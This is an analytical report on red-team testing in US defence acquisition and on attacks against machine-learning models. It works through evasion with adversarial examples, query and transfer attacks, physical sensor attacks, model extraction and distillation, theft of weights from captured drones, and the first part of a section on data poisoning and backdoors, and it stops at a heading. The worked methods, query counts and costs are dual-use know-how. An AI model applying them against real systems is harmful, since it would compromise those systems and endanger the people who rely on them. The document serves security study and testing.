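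In the defence authorisation act for 2024, Congress also required a review of the department's red teams and a plan for them, and DOT&E listed the task as complete in March 2026. The 2023 shortage has probably not disappeared, because a plan alone doesn't train operators. In the same report, DOT&E still listed cyber among the gaps in the department's ability to test.

In a memorandum of 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the testing office to drop functions that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. The office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth expected the changes to save $300 million a year and make the office more efficient. Congress's auditors at GAO found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes did streamline some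 processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

The office's oversight list also shrank. GAO counted 90 programmes removed after the order, some because the programme was cancelled or merged with another. The Project On Government Oversight, a campaigning group, put the number at 99 in POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. DOT&E's own totals are 265 systems in September 2024 and 173 a year later, a net loss of 92. (Breaking Defense gives 173 as the total before the removals, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.)

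The list leaves out many of the fastest-moving programmes. The middle tier of acquisition is a purchasing route that skips some usual steps so the services can field equipment quickly. In fiscal year 2024 the office received $10.6 million specifically to expand its oversight of these programmes. In February 2026 its list included 15 of them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), although the services had approved 97 programmes for this route in fiscal year 2024.

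Most red teams belong to the services, so the cuts didn't directly weaken them. Losing the people who check the teams' work is more likely to do damage. DOT&E's action officers, who each follow a set of programmes, examine the test plans. An officer who knows a weapon well can notice that a plan calls for an advanced attacker but includes no tool for the weapon's data bus, which someone who moved from another field last month may miss. Staff told GAO that gaps in expertise had appeared in electronic warfare, which probably matters for attacks by radio. DOT&E also can't insist on the advanced level for programmes that leave the oversight list, because they no longer need its approval.

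The office's cyber assessment programme survived, and DOT&E reported that it was still working with Cyber Command in fiscal year 2025. The programme had paid for the persistent operations and lent specialists to the red teams. Congress originally mandated the assessments, which may have protected the programme from an order aimed at functions the law didn't require.

### When "tested at advanced" describes only the plan

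The attacker level of a test can mean the level DOT&E requires in its guidance, the level the agency writes into the test plan, or the level the red team manages to portray. The phrase "tested against an advanced threat" could refer to any of the three. Given the evidence from 2019, a reader with no other information should assume it refers to the planned level.

The difference matters most when the system withstands the test, because an advanced attacker starting from the same position could do whatever a moderate red team did and might also succeed where it failed.

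For the reader to tell the planned level from the portrayed one, the report has to describe the attack in some detail. In the notional test of a brigade's command-and-control system, the entries might look like this:

| Subject | Entry that describes the plan | Entry that describes the portrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Advanced | Planned as advanced, portrayed as moderate |
| Time | Two-week test | Nine working days on the network; the team got its knowledge of the system from the programme's documents |
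| Tools | Red-team tools | Customised versions of public tools; nothing written for this system |
| Hardware | Whole system in scope | The team had no tool for the radio link |
| Scale | One certified red team | Four operators; no attack through neighbouring units or the manufacturer |
| Stealth | Defenders detected the intrusion | Defenders noticed after three hours, when the team hurriedly tried one stolen password on many machines |

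The last row shows why the detail is important. According to the right-hand entry, the defenders caught a team that was short of time, and an attacker with six months might never have made the same mistake. The left-hand entry alone makes the result look like a success for the defenders.

The report should also list the techniques in the validated threat that the team did not try and give the reason for each omission, because the remedy depends on the reason. If the team lacked skill, the services can train operators or buy tools. If it lacked time, the agency can lengthen the test. If it lacked permission, the owner of the equipment can allow an attack on a cyber range.

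Somebody also has to decide which level the red team reached. It knows best what it did, but it may overrate itself, and the programme office benefits if a system that survived appears to have faced a strong attacker. The intelligence body that validated the threat is better placed to judge, because it knows how the real enemy behaves and has less at stake in the result.

Much of this detail would have to be classified, since a list of attacks that nobody tried would be useful to an enemy. The planned and portrayed levels alone reveal much less. DOT&E published the general finding about its red teams in 2019, so it could probably publish both levels for many individual tests.

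## Evasion: what an attacker needs to make a model misread its input

In 2023 the testing office was only beginning to prepare red teams to attack machine-learning systems. Those teams will probably use evasion most, because the attacker changes only the input x and doesn't have to touch the model. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes the aim as an adversarial example, an input that the model puts in a class the attacker chose, often after a very small change. For example, a person would still recognize the truck in an altered picture that the model misclassifies.

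### How evasion differs from camouflage and jamming

A camouflage net hides a truck from both people and models, so an analyst looking at the drone's picture sees bushes and the model mislabels it for the same reason. Jamming acts on the sensor, and a jammed receiver delivers noise or nothing. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, defines electronic warfare, which includes jamming, as the use of directed energy to control the electromagnetic environment or degrade sensing instruments.

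In evasion, the sensor works normally and its data still show the object, such as a truck, but the model's output is wrong. One check is to give the same data to a competent analyst. If the analyst can name the object and the model can't, the cause is either evasion or an ordinary model error. This check works poorly for data that people can't easily read, such as raw radar returns.

One operation can combine these methods. DARPA's call includes emitters that alter sensor data subtly enough to produce an adversarial example, which is evasion carried out with jamming equipment. The distinction still matters for repairs, because a sturdier receiver helps against jamming but may well not help a model that misreads clear input.

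### The smallest change that works

Evasion has a simple general form. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ; w) ≠ f(x; w), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size the attacker can use, for example without a person noticing. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t needs f(x + δ; w) = t, which is harder. Researchers often measure size by the largest change to any single number in the input. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so a limit of 16/255 means no pixel value changes by more than 16.

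A model with three inputs shows how the search works. Suppose it computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ and answers "truck" when the score is above zero. Its weights are (2, −1, 1), and the input (1, 1, 1) gives a score of 2. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first and third inputs and raises the second. If each moves by ε, the score falls by

ε(2 + 1 + 1) = 4ε.

The smallest uniform change that reaches the decision boundary is therefore the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 2/4 = 0.5. The altered input is (0.5, 1.5, 0.5), and its score is zero. Any further change in the same direction changes the label.

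The direction of each change matters as much as its size. If the attacker moved each input by 0.5 up or down at random, only one of the eight possible combinations would reach the boundary. With n inputs and weights of similar size, a well-aimed change moves the score about √n times as far as a random change of the same size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the factor is about 390. A change too small for a person to see can therefore alter a label, even when ordinary camera noise of the same strength does not. Real models behave roughly linearly only over very small changes, so attackers repeat the calculation in many short steps.

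### An attacker who knows the model fully

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute which way to change each pixel to make the model misread an image. Two research groups independently worked out how to do this in 2013, according to NIST, and later methods found smaller changes or found them faster. The attacker does this work on a private copy of the model and so sends no queries to the target.

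Published success rates for this attacker are close to 100 per cent. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports an attack on models that match pictures with captions. It succeeded every time on two of eight measures, presumably those taken on the model whose weights the attacker held, and 82 to 95 per cent of the time on the other six. A rate of 100 per cent is hard to interpret without ε, the limit on the size of the change, because a large enough change will defeat any model.

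The record of failed defences is better evidence. NIST cites two researchers who bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and another group that broke thirteen proposed defences by adapting its attack to each. NIST names three approaches that have held up, including adversarial training, in which engineers add adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data. But all three add computing time or reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and NIST still calls the problem open.

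The main constraint on an attacker is knowledge of the model. Skill matters less than it did because ready-made software exists, and DOT&E refers testers to one such package, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The model's weights are much harder to get, and laboratory studies usually assume that the attacker already has them. Like a cyber test that starts with borrowed credentials, these studies do not account for the chance of gaining access. DARPA makes the same criticism of earlier research and says it will not give its own red team any model weights before an attack.

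### An attacker who can only send queries

An attacker learns more from queries when the system returns scores than when it returns only a label. In the three-input model, an attacker who sees scores can raise the first input by 0.1, see the score rise from 2 to 2.2, and conclude that the input's weight is 2. Four queries, including the original, reveal all three weights. An attacker who sees only the label "truck" learns almost nothing from the same four queries, because the label never changes.

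Attacks that use scores are therefore generally stronger, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) points out. Researchers usually limit both the number of queries this kind of attacker can make and the size of the change to the input. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful if, within both limits, the correct label's score drops below another label's.

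NIST says recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. But an attacker who sees only labels and wants one particular wrong class generally needs 10,000 to 50,000, according to *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025). The two figures probably describe different tasks, since any wrong answer is easier to find than a chosen one. In *GuidedRay* (2026), which studies attacks aimed at a chosen class, the attacker also starts with at least one image that the target model already puts in that class.

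Money is rarely the obstacle. If a service charged a tenth of a cent per query, 50,000 queries would cost $50. At one query a second, they would take about 14 hours, which is inconvenient but manageable.

Secrecy is harder to maintain. Attacks that rely on labels send long runs of nearly identical inputs, up to tens of thousands, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). A defender who stores and compares recent inputs can notice the pattern. Routine processing may also alter the attacker's picture before it reaches the model. Ordinary image compression can greatly weaken adversarial examples even though it wasn't installed as a defence, according to *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025).

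The label-only attacker is realistic against an online service, which returns a label to anyone who asks, but less so against a weapon. Researchers often describe this attacker as the realistic one, and *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) calls it the most limited and "hence the most practical". However, a drone doesn't send its labels to the enemy, so an enemy who wants to query the model usually has to capture a working drone, put scenes in front of its camera and watch what it does. For weapons, then, the limiting need is physical presence, in the form of possession of a working example. For online services, none of the four needs is severe, and the attacker mostly has to worry about query limits and detection.

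### An attacker who works on a surrogate

An attacker who has neither the target model's weights nor its outputs can build an adversarial example on a surrogate model, and the example may transfer to the target. The surrogate may be a public model or a set of several models. An attacker who can query the target may instead use a copy made from its outputs. Transfer works because models trained on the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

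The three-input model also shows how transfer goes wrong. If the surrogate's weights are (1, −1, 2), their signs match the target's, and the change computed on the surrogate also reaches the target's boundary at 0.5. If the surrogate's weights are (1, 1, 1), the sign of the second weight is wrong. The attacker then lowers all three inputs, and the target's score falls by only 2ε, so the attacker needs a change of 1, twice as large as before.

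Recent measurements on commercial models mostly use vision-language models, which take pictures and text together. The table includes results from the 2026 study of bias correction and from *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which asked each target whether a picture and a caption matched.

| Target | Study | Success of transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini | *On Success and Simplicity* | 69% on each |
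| GPT-5 nano | *On Success and Simplicity* | 33% |
| GPT-5 mini | *On Success and Simplicity* | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 | *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* | 68%, up from 53% with an earlier method |
| GPT-4o | *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* | 67%, up from 59% with an earlier method |

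The drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is too large to be chance, since sampling error is around three percentage points with about 1,000 picture-caption pairs per target. But these rows show only one attack, and the same researchers proposed a stronger one. The rates from the two studies also aren't comparable. For Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, an attack counted as a success if the model's description no longer resembled the picture closely enough, which is a weaker result than making a model identify a chosen object.

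Attacks that make a model report an object the attacker chose sometimes transfer to other models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes a picture of a panda that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described as a dog in their ordinary browser versions. The researchers picked the paper's example pictures as illustrations, so the pictures show that such attacks are possible but not how often they work.

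Commercial models are harder targets because they differ more from the surrogates that attackers can get, according to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026). It got better results by using several surrogates at once and varying the input. *ADVEDM* (2025) tested two attacks on models meant to guide robots, using four surrogates and 100 images with a limit of 16/255. Success was about 20 per cent lower for one attack and 30 per cent lower for the other than in a test where the attacker knew part of the target.

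Even a few queries can help a great deal. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, a label-only attack on a standard image classifier needed an average of 10,522 queries. Starting from a change prepared on a surrogate cut the average to 2,350. Half of the images needed no more than 12 queries, so the other half must have averaged about 4,700. An attacker can't tell beforehand which half a given image belongs to. The gain was smaller in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025), where adding queries improved on transfer alone by 5.1 per cent.

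The attacker is again limited mainly by knowledge, though it can be less exact. The attacker has to guess which models the target resembles, and without seeing any of the target's outputs can't check that guess before the real attack. The figures for commercial assistants are only a rough guide to weapons, because DARPA expects near-term military systems to rely on classification and detection models, and a model trained on classified images may not closely resemble any public one. If the contractor started from a public model, as is common in industry, the attacker's guess becomes much easier.

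### Physical attacks on sensors

In all these results, the attacker could set every pixel. On a battlefield, the attacker usually has to change the scene and let the target's sensor produce the pixels.

In early demonstrations, researchers misled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, and others put black and white stickers on road signs. DARPA (2019) cited a case in which a model read a stop sign altered with stickers as a 45 mph speed limit. NIST notes that detectors, which must find objects as well as name them, are harder to fool than classifiers, because an attacker's pattern has to work at different distances, angles and scales. Attackers can compensate for some of this variation by optimising a pattern over many simulated views at once.

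Distance alone severely limits what a printed pattern can do. A camera with a 60-degree view and 1,920 pixels across covers about 115 metres at a range of 100 metres, so a panel one metre wide takes up about 17 pixels. At 500 metres it takes up about three, and any fine detail in the pattern is lost. A zoom lens brings the detail back, but the attacker doesn't choose the lens. The printer may not reproduce the colours accurately, and light, glare and rain also change them.

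Adding sensors to a vehicle that brakes when any of them detects an obstacle makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real obstacle, but can make it easier to trigger braking for one that isn't there. Suppose a pattern fools the vehicle's camera 60 per cent of the time, a heat source fools its thermal sensor 50 per cent of the time, and the two are independent. To hide a real obstacle, the attacker must fool both sensors, which works 30 per cent of the time. To make the vehicle brake for an obstacle that isn't there, the attacker needs to fool only one, and trying both works 80 per cent of the time.

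Most evasion cases outside the laboratory are crude. According to NIST, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and other people's photographs in the second half of 2020. NIST doesn't say how many worked. Researchers who examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without running an optimisation. A red team that tries only mathematically refined patterns could therefore miss the most likely attack.

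DARPA's programmes show how little is known about adversarial attacks on military AI. Its first large effort, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), began work on defences in 2019. By early 2024 DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and planned to wind the programme down (DefenseScoop, 2024). Its next programme in this field, SABER, is building a red team. The programme manager's briefing to possible contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), states that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA regards the laboratory results as an upper bound on what attackers could achieve in the field.

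SABER plans two exercises, each lasting nine months with four week-long experiments. In one, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle that may carry optical and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar and radar. In the other, it tries to make drones fail reconnaissance or strike missions. DARPA grades the red team with the formula

ARTE = 1/(θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C),

in which P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a scale up to 1, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. The target is a 40 per cent improvement by the last experiment.

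Suppose an attack cuts the vehicle's speed from 20 to 12 km/h, so P is 0.6, while T is 0.6 and C is 0.3. With equal weights the score is 2. The red team could reach 2.8, the 40 per cent target, by cutting T to 0.17 while the vehicle's speed under attack stayed at 12 km/h. Readers of the results will therefore need all three numbers, especially P, which is the mission effect.

No exercise results appear to be public yet. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the 24-month programme started then, the ground-vehicle exercise would run until about February 2027 and the drone exercise until late that year. DOT&E is among the programme's partners, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI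 Red Teaming*, so the methods may eventually reach ordinary operational tests.

Most physical attacks are limited mainly by the need for physical presence. Somebody has to get a panel, a projector or an emitter into the sensor's view at the right place and time, on ground the other side may be watching. Attacks on a model that identifies enemy vehicles are an exception, because the enemy can paint its own trucks in its own depot, without hurry and for the price of the paint. That enemy is limited by knowledge instead, because it can't easily test whether the paint works.

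Defenders may not notice either kind of attack. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British Foreign Office, concluded from five scenarios that people would struggle to tell a deliberate attack from the normal malfunction of a fragile model. This is a judgement, but a plausible one, because a painted truck leaves no entry in a network log and causes no camera fault. An adversarial assessment measures detection time from an intrusion, and here there is none. Testers would instead have to record when the operators stopped trusting the model's label, and whether they had a reason to.

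## Extraction: what an attacker needs to copy a model

An attacker who prepares a deceptive input on a surrogate has to guess how closely the surrogate resembles the target. A copy of the target removes the guesswork and can have other uses. Extraction produces such a copy, either by querying the model or by stealing its weights from a computer that stores them or from captured equipment that runs the model. Stealing the weights gives the attacker the exact model, while querying alone nearly always gives an approximation.

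### Recovering the weights or imitating the answers

An attacker who sends queries to a target model can try to work out its weights, or can train a different model to give similar answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes two standards for judging the copy. A copy has high accuracy if it performs as well as the target on a particular kind of task. It has high fidelity if it gives nearly the same answer as the target on every valid input.

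Suppose a model labels 95 of 100 vehicle pictures correctly. An equally accurate copy also gets 95 right, but its five mistakes may be on different pictures, so the two models could disagree on as many as ten. A high-fidelity copy makes the same five mistakes. Accuracy is enough for a company that wants a cheap product, but an enemy needs fidelity to know which trucks the original will miss.

### Why d + 1 queries solve a linear model

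The three-input truck model that gave up its weights to four queries is one case of a general rule. A linear model with d inputs computes the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where b is a constant. The attacker doesn't know the d weights or the constant, which makes d + 1 unknowns. Each query with a visible score supplies one linear equation in those unknowns, so d + 1 independent queries determine all of them.

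One easy choice of queries is an input of all zeros, which returns b, and d inputs that each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The input with its 1 in position i returns w_i + b. If the model is s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return 5, 8 and 3. Subtracting 5 from the last two gives the weights, 3 and −2.

The queries must be independent, meaning that the attacker couldn't have predicted any score from the others. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) return 5, 6 and 7. The third score is predictable from the first two, so all the attacker learns about the two weights is that they add up to 1.

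Some services return a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) instead of the score. This doesn't protect the model, because the attacker can compute s = ln(p/(1 − p)) and proceed as before. An attacker who sees only labels has to search for the points where the label changes, which takes many queries per weight. Even then, the attacker can never learn the overall scale, because models such as 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5 and 30x₁ − 20x₂ + 50 give the same label to every input.

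An attacker who sees exact scores would need about 42 hours, at one query a second, to copy a linear model with the 150,528 inputs of a small colour image. Modern image and language models are much harder to copy because they put non-linear steps between many layers of weights, so their answers don't form a set of linear equations. Researchers have recovered some small networks almost exactly, but Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why those methods fail on commercial language models. For example, commercial models are far larger, return rounded numbers and take text as input, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts.

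### Stealing one layer of a commercial model

Carlini and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by attacking only the last layer, which is linear. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. The last layer produces these scores by multiplying h internal numbers by a matrix W that has one row for each of the l tokens. The width h is much smaller than l, so the l scores can vary in only h independent ways.

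The attacker sends many random prompts and collects the list of scores for each. After h independent lists, every new one is a linear combination of earlier ones, so the attacker can find h by counting the independent lists. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a known width, the count stopped at 2,048, the correct width. The attacker can also recover W from the lists, but only multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

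OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers raised four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a reference token, and so recovered four scores per query. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 1,024, this takes 12,500 queries for each prompt and about 12.8 million for the whole layer.

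They ran the attack with OpenAI's permission, and the company confirmed the widths.

| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1, under 2 million queries | $4, under 20 million queries |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2, under 4 million queries | $12, under 40 million queries |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2, under 4 million queries | Not carried out; about $12 |
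| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200, under 40 million queries | Not carried out; about $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800, under 40 million queries | Not carried out; about $8,000 |

The attack is very cheap, but the researchers saw no practical consequence of knowing this one layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. OpenAI and Google changed their services after learning of the attack. One suggested change, preventing users from combining adjusted scores with visible probabilities, makes the attack about ten times more expensive. That would raise the price for ada from $4 to $40, which is still too low to deter an attacker. Removing the option to adjust scores would stop this attack altogether, but customers who use the option legitimately would lose it.

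### Large-scale copying through paid access

No published method recovers all the weights of a commercial language model, so anyone who wants a working rival has to imitate the original. The usual technique is distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on the answers of a stronger teacher model. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model without permission is disputed.

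A modest project needs few answers from the model it copies. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's models.

The campaigns that American companies complain about are thousands of times larger. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Eastland's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, describes a later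 letter to US officials in which Anthropic claimed that operators linked to Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between April and June through almost 25,000 accounts. Alibaba had no comment.

Neither account gives a cost. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens of output at $15 per million tokens, it would cost three cents, and 28.8 million exchanges would cost about $860,000. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The distiller still has to pay to train the student, and according to Reuters the method can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. It can preserve selected skills in a smaller model, which is often what the developer wants.

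The attackers needed concealment more than technical skill, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and bans accounts that it catches. They bought it from proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

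Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, so its attributions need outside support. NSA, CISA and FBI provided some in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026). The agencies named six Chinese companies, said that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and reported that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

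The advisory has at least one error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also called distillation a common and neutral technique, which defends the practice more than it denies that it happened. The copying very probably took place on a large scale, but the exact totals for each company are less certain.

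Providers can make extraction harder. Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that the amount of data distillers collect had fallen by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company measured this in reasoning tokens, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. If distillers needed as much data as before and couldn't find new ways in, a campaign that once took three months would now take between two and a half and 25 years. But Anthropic described the evidence as early, and it can count only the extraction that it detects. The three agencies also advised companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the student model learns from worse material.

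### RAND's five classes of attacker

Stealing the weights takes different abilities, which RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) tries to grade for the largest commercial models. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 methods of attack. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribed employees, compromised suppliers and an armed break-in. The list also includes extraction by query and distillation.

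RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on an operation's money, expertise, staff, existing infrastructure and any access it already has to the victim. The table shows approximately how these classes match the Joint Staff's levels.

| RAND class | Typical operation | Nearest threat level | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Nascent | Little |
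| OC2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | Limited | RAND's class describes a low-effort attack, whoever carries it out |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Limited to moderate | The Joint Staff's moderate attacker has a state's resources; RAND's class includes disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Ordinary operations by leading state services | Advanced, sometimes extreme | RAND looks at resources, the Joint Staff at how an attacker behaves |
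| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Extreme or beyond | RAND reserves this class for rare operations |

The biggest difference is that RAND grades operations, while the Joint Staff grades attackers. Russia's SVR is always an extreme attacker on the military scale. On RAND's scale, it might mount an OC4 operation against a parts supplier and an OC5 operation against the one laboratory its government cares about most. RAND notes that even the most advanced states rarely carry out operations of the highest class. A red team that portrayed an advanced attacker perfectly would therefore not show how a system would fare against an operation of that class.

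RAND's grade also includes the attacker's access, which military testers record separately as the starting position. OC3 therefore includes both a professional gang and an unskilled employee with a grudge and a password. RAND's estimate for each attack describes the class member best placed to carry it out, so the estimates taken together overstate what any one member could do. For example, the gang may be able to write an exploit and the employee may be able to walk into the server room, but probably neither can do both.

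The experts scored each of the 38 attack methods from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation using it was to succeed against an average technology company. Eight were probably infeasible for the lowest three classes of attacker but feasible for OC4 or OC5. This implies that criminals or insiders have some chance with most of the others. The experts agreed more closely about weaker attackers than stronger ones, and they agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

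RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years. Building on this work, RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a purpose-built facility for running models, with data links that physically carry traffic in only one direction. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another later RAND study, applies the five classes to the know-how behind models and counts 44 ways to steal it. Some of that know-how can leak in a short conversation, and a state that obtains it may be able to train its own model without copying an existing one.

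### When the model is inside a weapon

RAND assumed that a model is very large and that its owner runs it online. A model in a drone or a missile is usually much smaller and works without a network. At 100 megabits a second, a thief needs about 22 hours to copy one terabyte, and a defender may well notice the traffic. Copying a 50-megabyte image-recognition model at that speed takes four seconds, and the model fits on a USB stick.

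Without a public query interface to the model, an attacker loses most ways of copying it through queries. The method for linear models and the attack on OpenAI's last layer both need numerical scores, and distillation needs thousands or millions of answers, far more than an enemy can gather by watching a drone in flight. An attacker can still steal the model from the contractor or a maintenance laptop, and RAND's classes apply to such thefts with little change.

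Installing a model in a weapon creates a new weakness, because an enemy can capture the weapon. RAND's priorities include keeping the weights on a small number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to them, but an army that installs a model in 1,000 drones sends 1,000 copies towards the enemy. Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in 2011 and three years later displayed what it said was a copy. Copying an aircraft's shape is different from reading its software, but engineers with a captured weapon can try both.

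To get the model, an attacker needs a wreck with its memory intact, a way to read the memory, and the key if the manufacturer encrypted it. They also need the model's structure, though RAND thinks they might be able to infer it from the weights. Each lost weapon gives the attacker another chance, and one success is enough. If each lost drone has a 2 per cent chance of yielding its model, the chance that at least one of 100 lost drones does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

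That calculation treats the drones as independent, which is right for crash damage but wrong for encryption. If a protected chip holds the key, all 100 attempts fail for the same reason until the enemy learns to open that kind of chip, and then every intact wreck becomes readable. The design of the chip can therefore matter more than the number of drones lost. Loading the key before each flight and erasing it when the power fails is safer, but a drone that restarts in the air would then lose its model.

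An enemy who can't read the memory may still be able to run the model. Engineers can disconnect a working drone's camera and feed the model their own images, controlling every pixel. They can then query it for free, without limit, and with no provider watching for suspicious patterns. They may see only the drone's final decisions, so they would probably get an imitation of the model and not its weights.

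Different groups can do different parts of this work. A militia with no computer skills can pick up a drone from a field and sell it to a state that has a laboratory. The militia's own threat level is therefore a poor measure of the risk to the model.

Exports can let an attacker copy a model without finding a wreck. A foreign buyer receives undamaged weapons, manuals and spare parts, and has years to examine them. Even if the buyer is trustworthy, its technicians can take bribes, its networks may be less secure, and a later government may have different allies. A seller can limit the loss by installing a different model in the export version. This helps less if the engineers made both models from the same starting model, because the two may make many of the same mistakes.

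### What a copy is worth

A copy of a commercial language model is valuable mostly for what it can do. RAND estimated that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the thief can use it without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. A distilled copy is less valuable because it has only some of the original's skills. It may also lack the original's safeguards, which is Anthropic's main security argument against distillation.

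A US weapon's model for recognising enemy vehicles is trained to find the thief's own trucks and tanks, so it would be of limited use in the thief's drones. It is more useful for testing. The thief can photograph every vehicle in its own army from many angles, find out which ones the model misses, and try deceptive patterns until one works, all without alerting anybody. The model's list of labels may also show which vehicles the US can tell apart, and so suggest what pictures it has of them.

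This advantage lasts until the owner replaces the model with one that makes different mistakes. That depends partly on whether the owner knows about the theft. A commander knows when a drone fails to return, but not whether the enemy recovered its memory in readable form. If an attacker quietly copies the model from a contractor's server, the owner may have no reason to replace it for years.

As with the brigade's copied records, an adversarial assessment would measure no mission effect from a copied model file, because the drones would fly as well as before. To measure the loss, testers would have to give the file to specialists, have them use it to prepare patterns, and fly the mission again against vehicles carrying those patterns.

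## Poisoning: what an attacker needs to corrupt a model before it is used

In poisoning, the attacker changes a weapon's model before the army receives it, by corrupting either the training data or the finished weights. This differs from theft, in which the attacker copies the model and leaves the original unchanged.

Some attackers add wrong labels or junk examples to the training data so that the model makes more mistakes on everything. Others plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that leaves the model's behavior normal until a trigger appears in its input. The trigger, a feature the attacker chose in advance, such as a yellow square on a truck's roof, makes the model give the attacker's answer.

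Ordinary accuracy tests are more likely to reveal label flipping than a backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared the two attacks on small image classifiers. Flipping labels visibly lowered ordinary accuracy. Backdoors in models that read handwritten digits changed accuracy by at most 1.15 percentage points, and the trigger nearly always worked. If poisoning cuts the number of trucks a vehicle detector finds from 95 in 100 to 80, developmental testers will see the fault and the contractor will have to retrain the model, but a backdoored detector will still find 95 and pass.

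### How a model learns a backdoor

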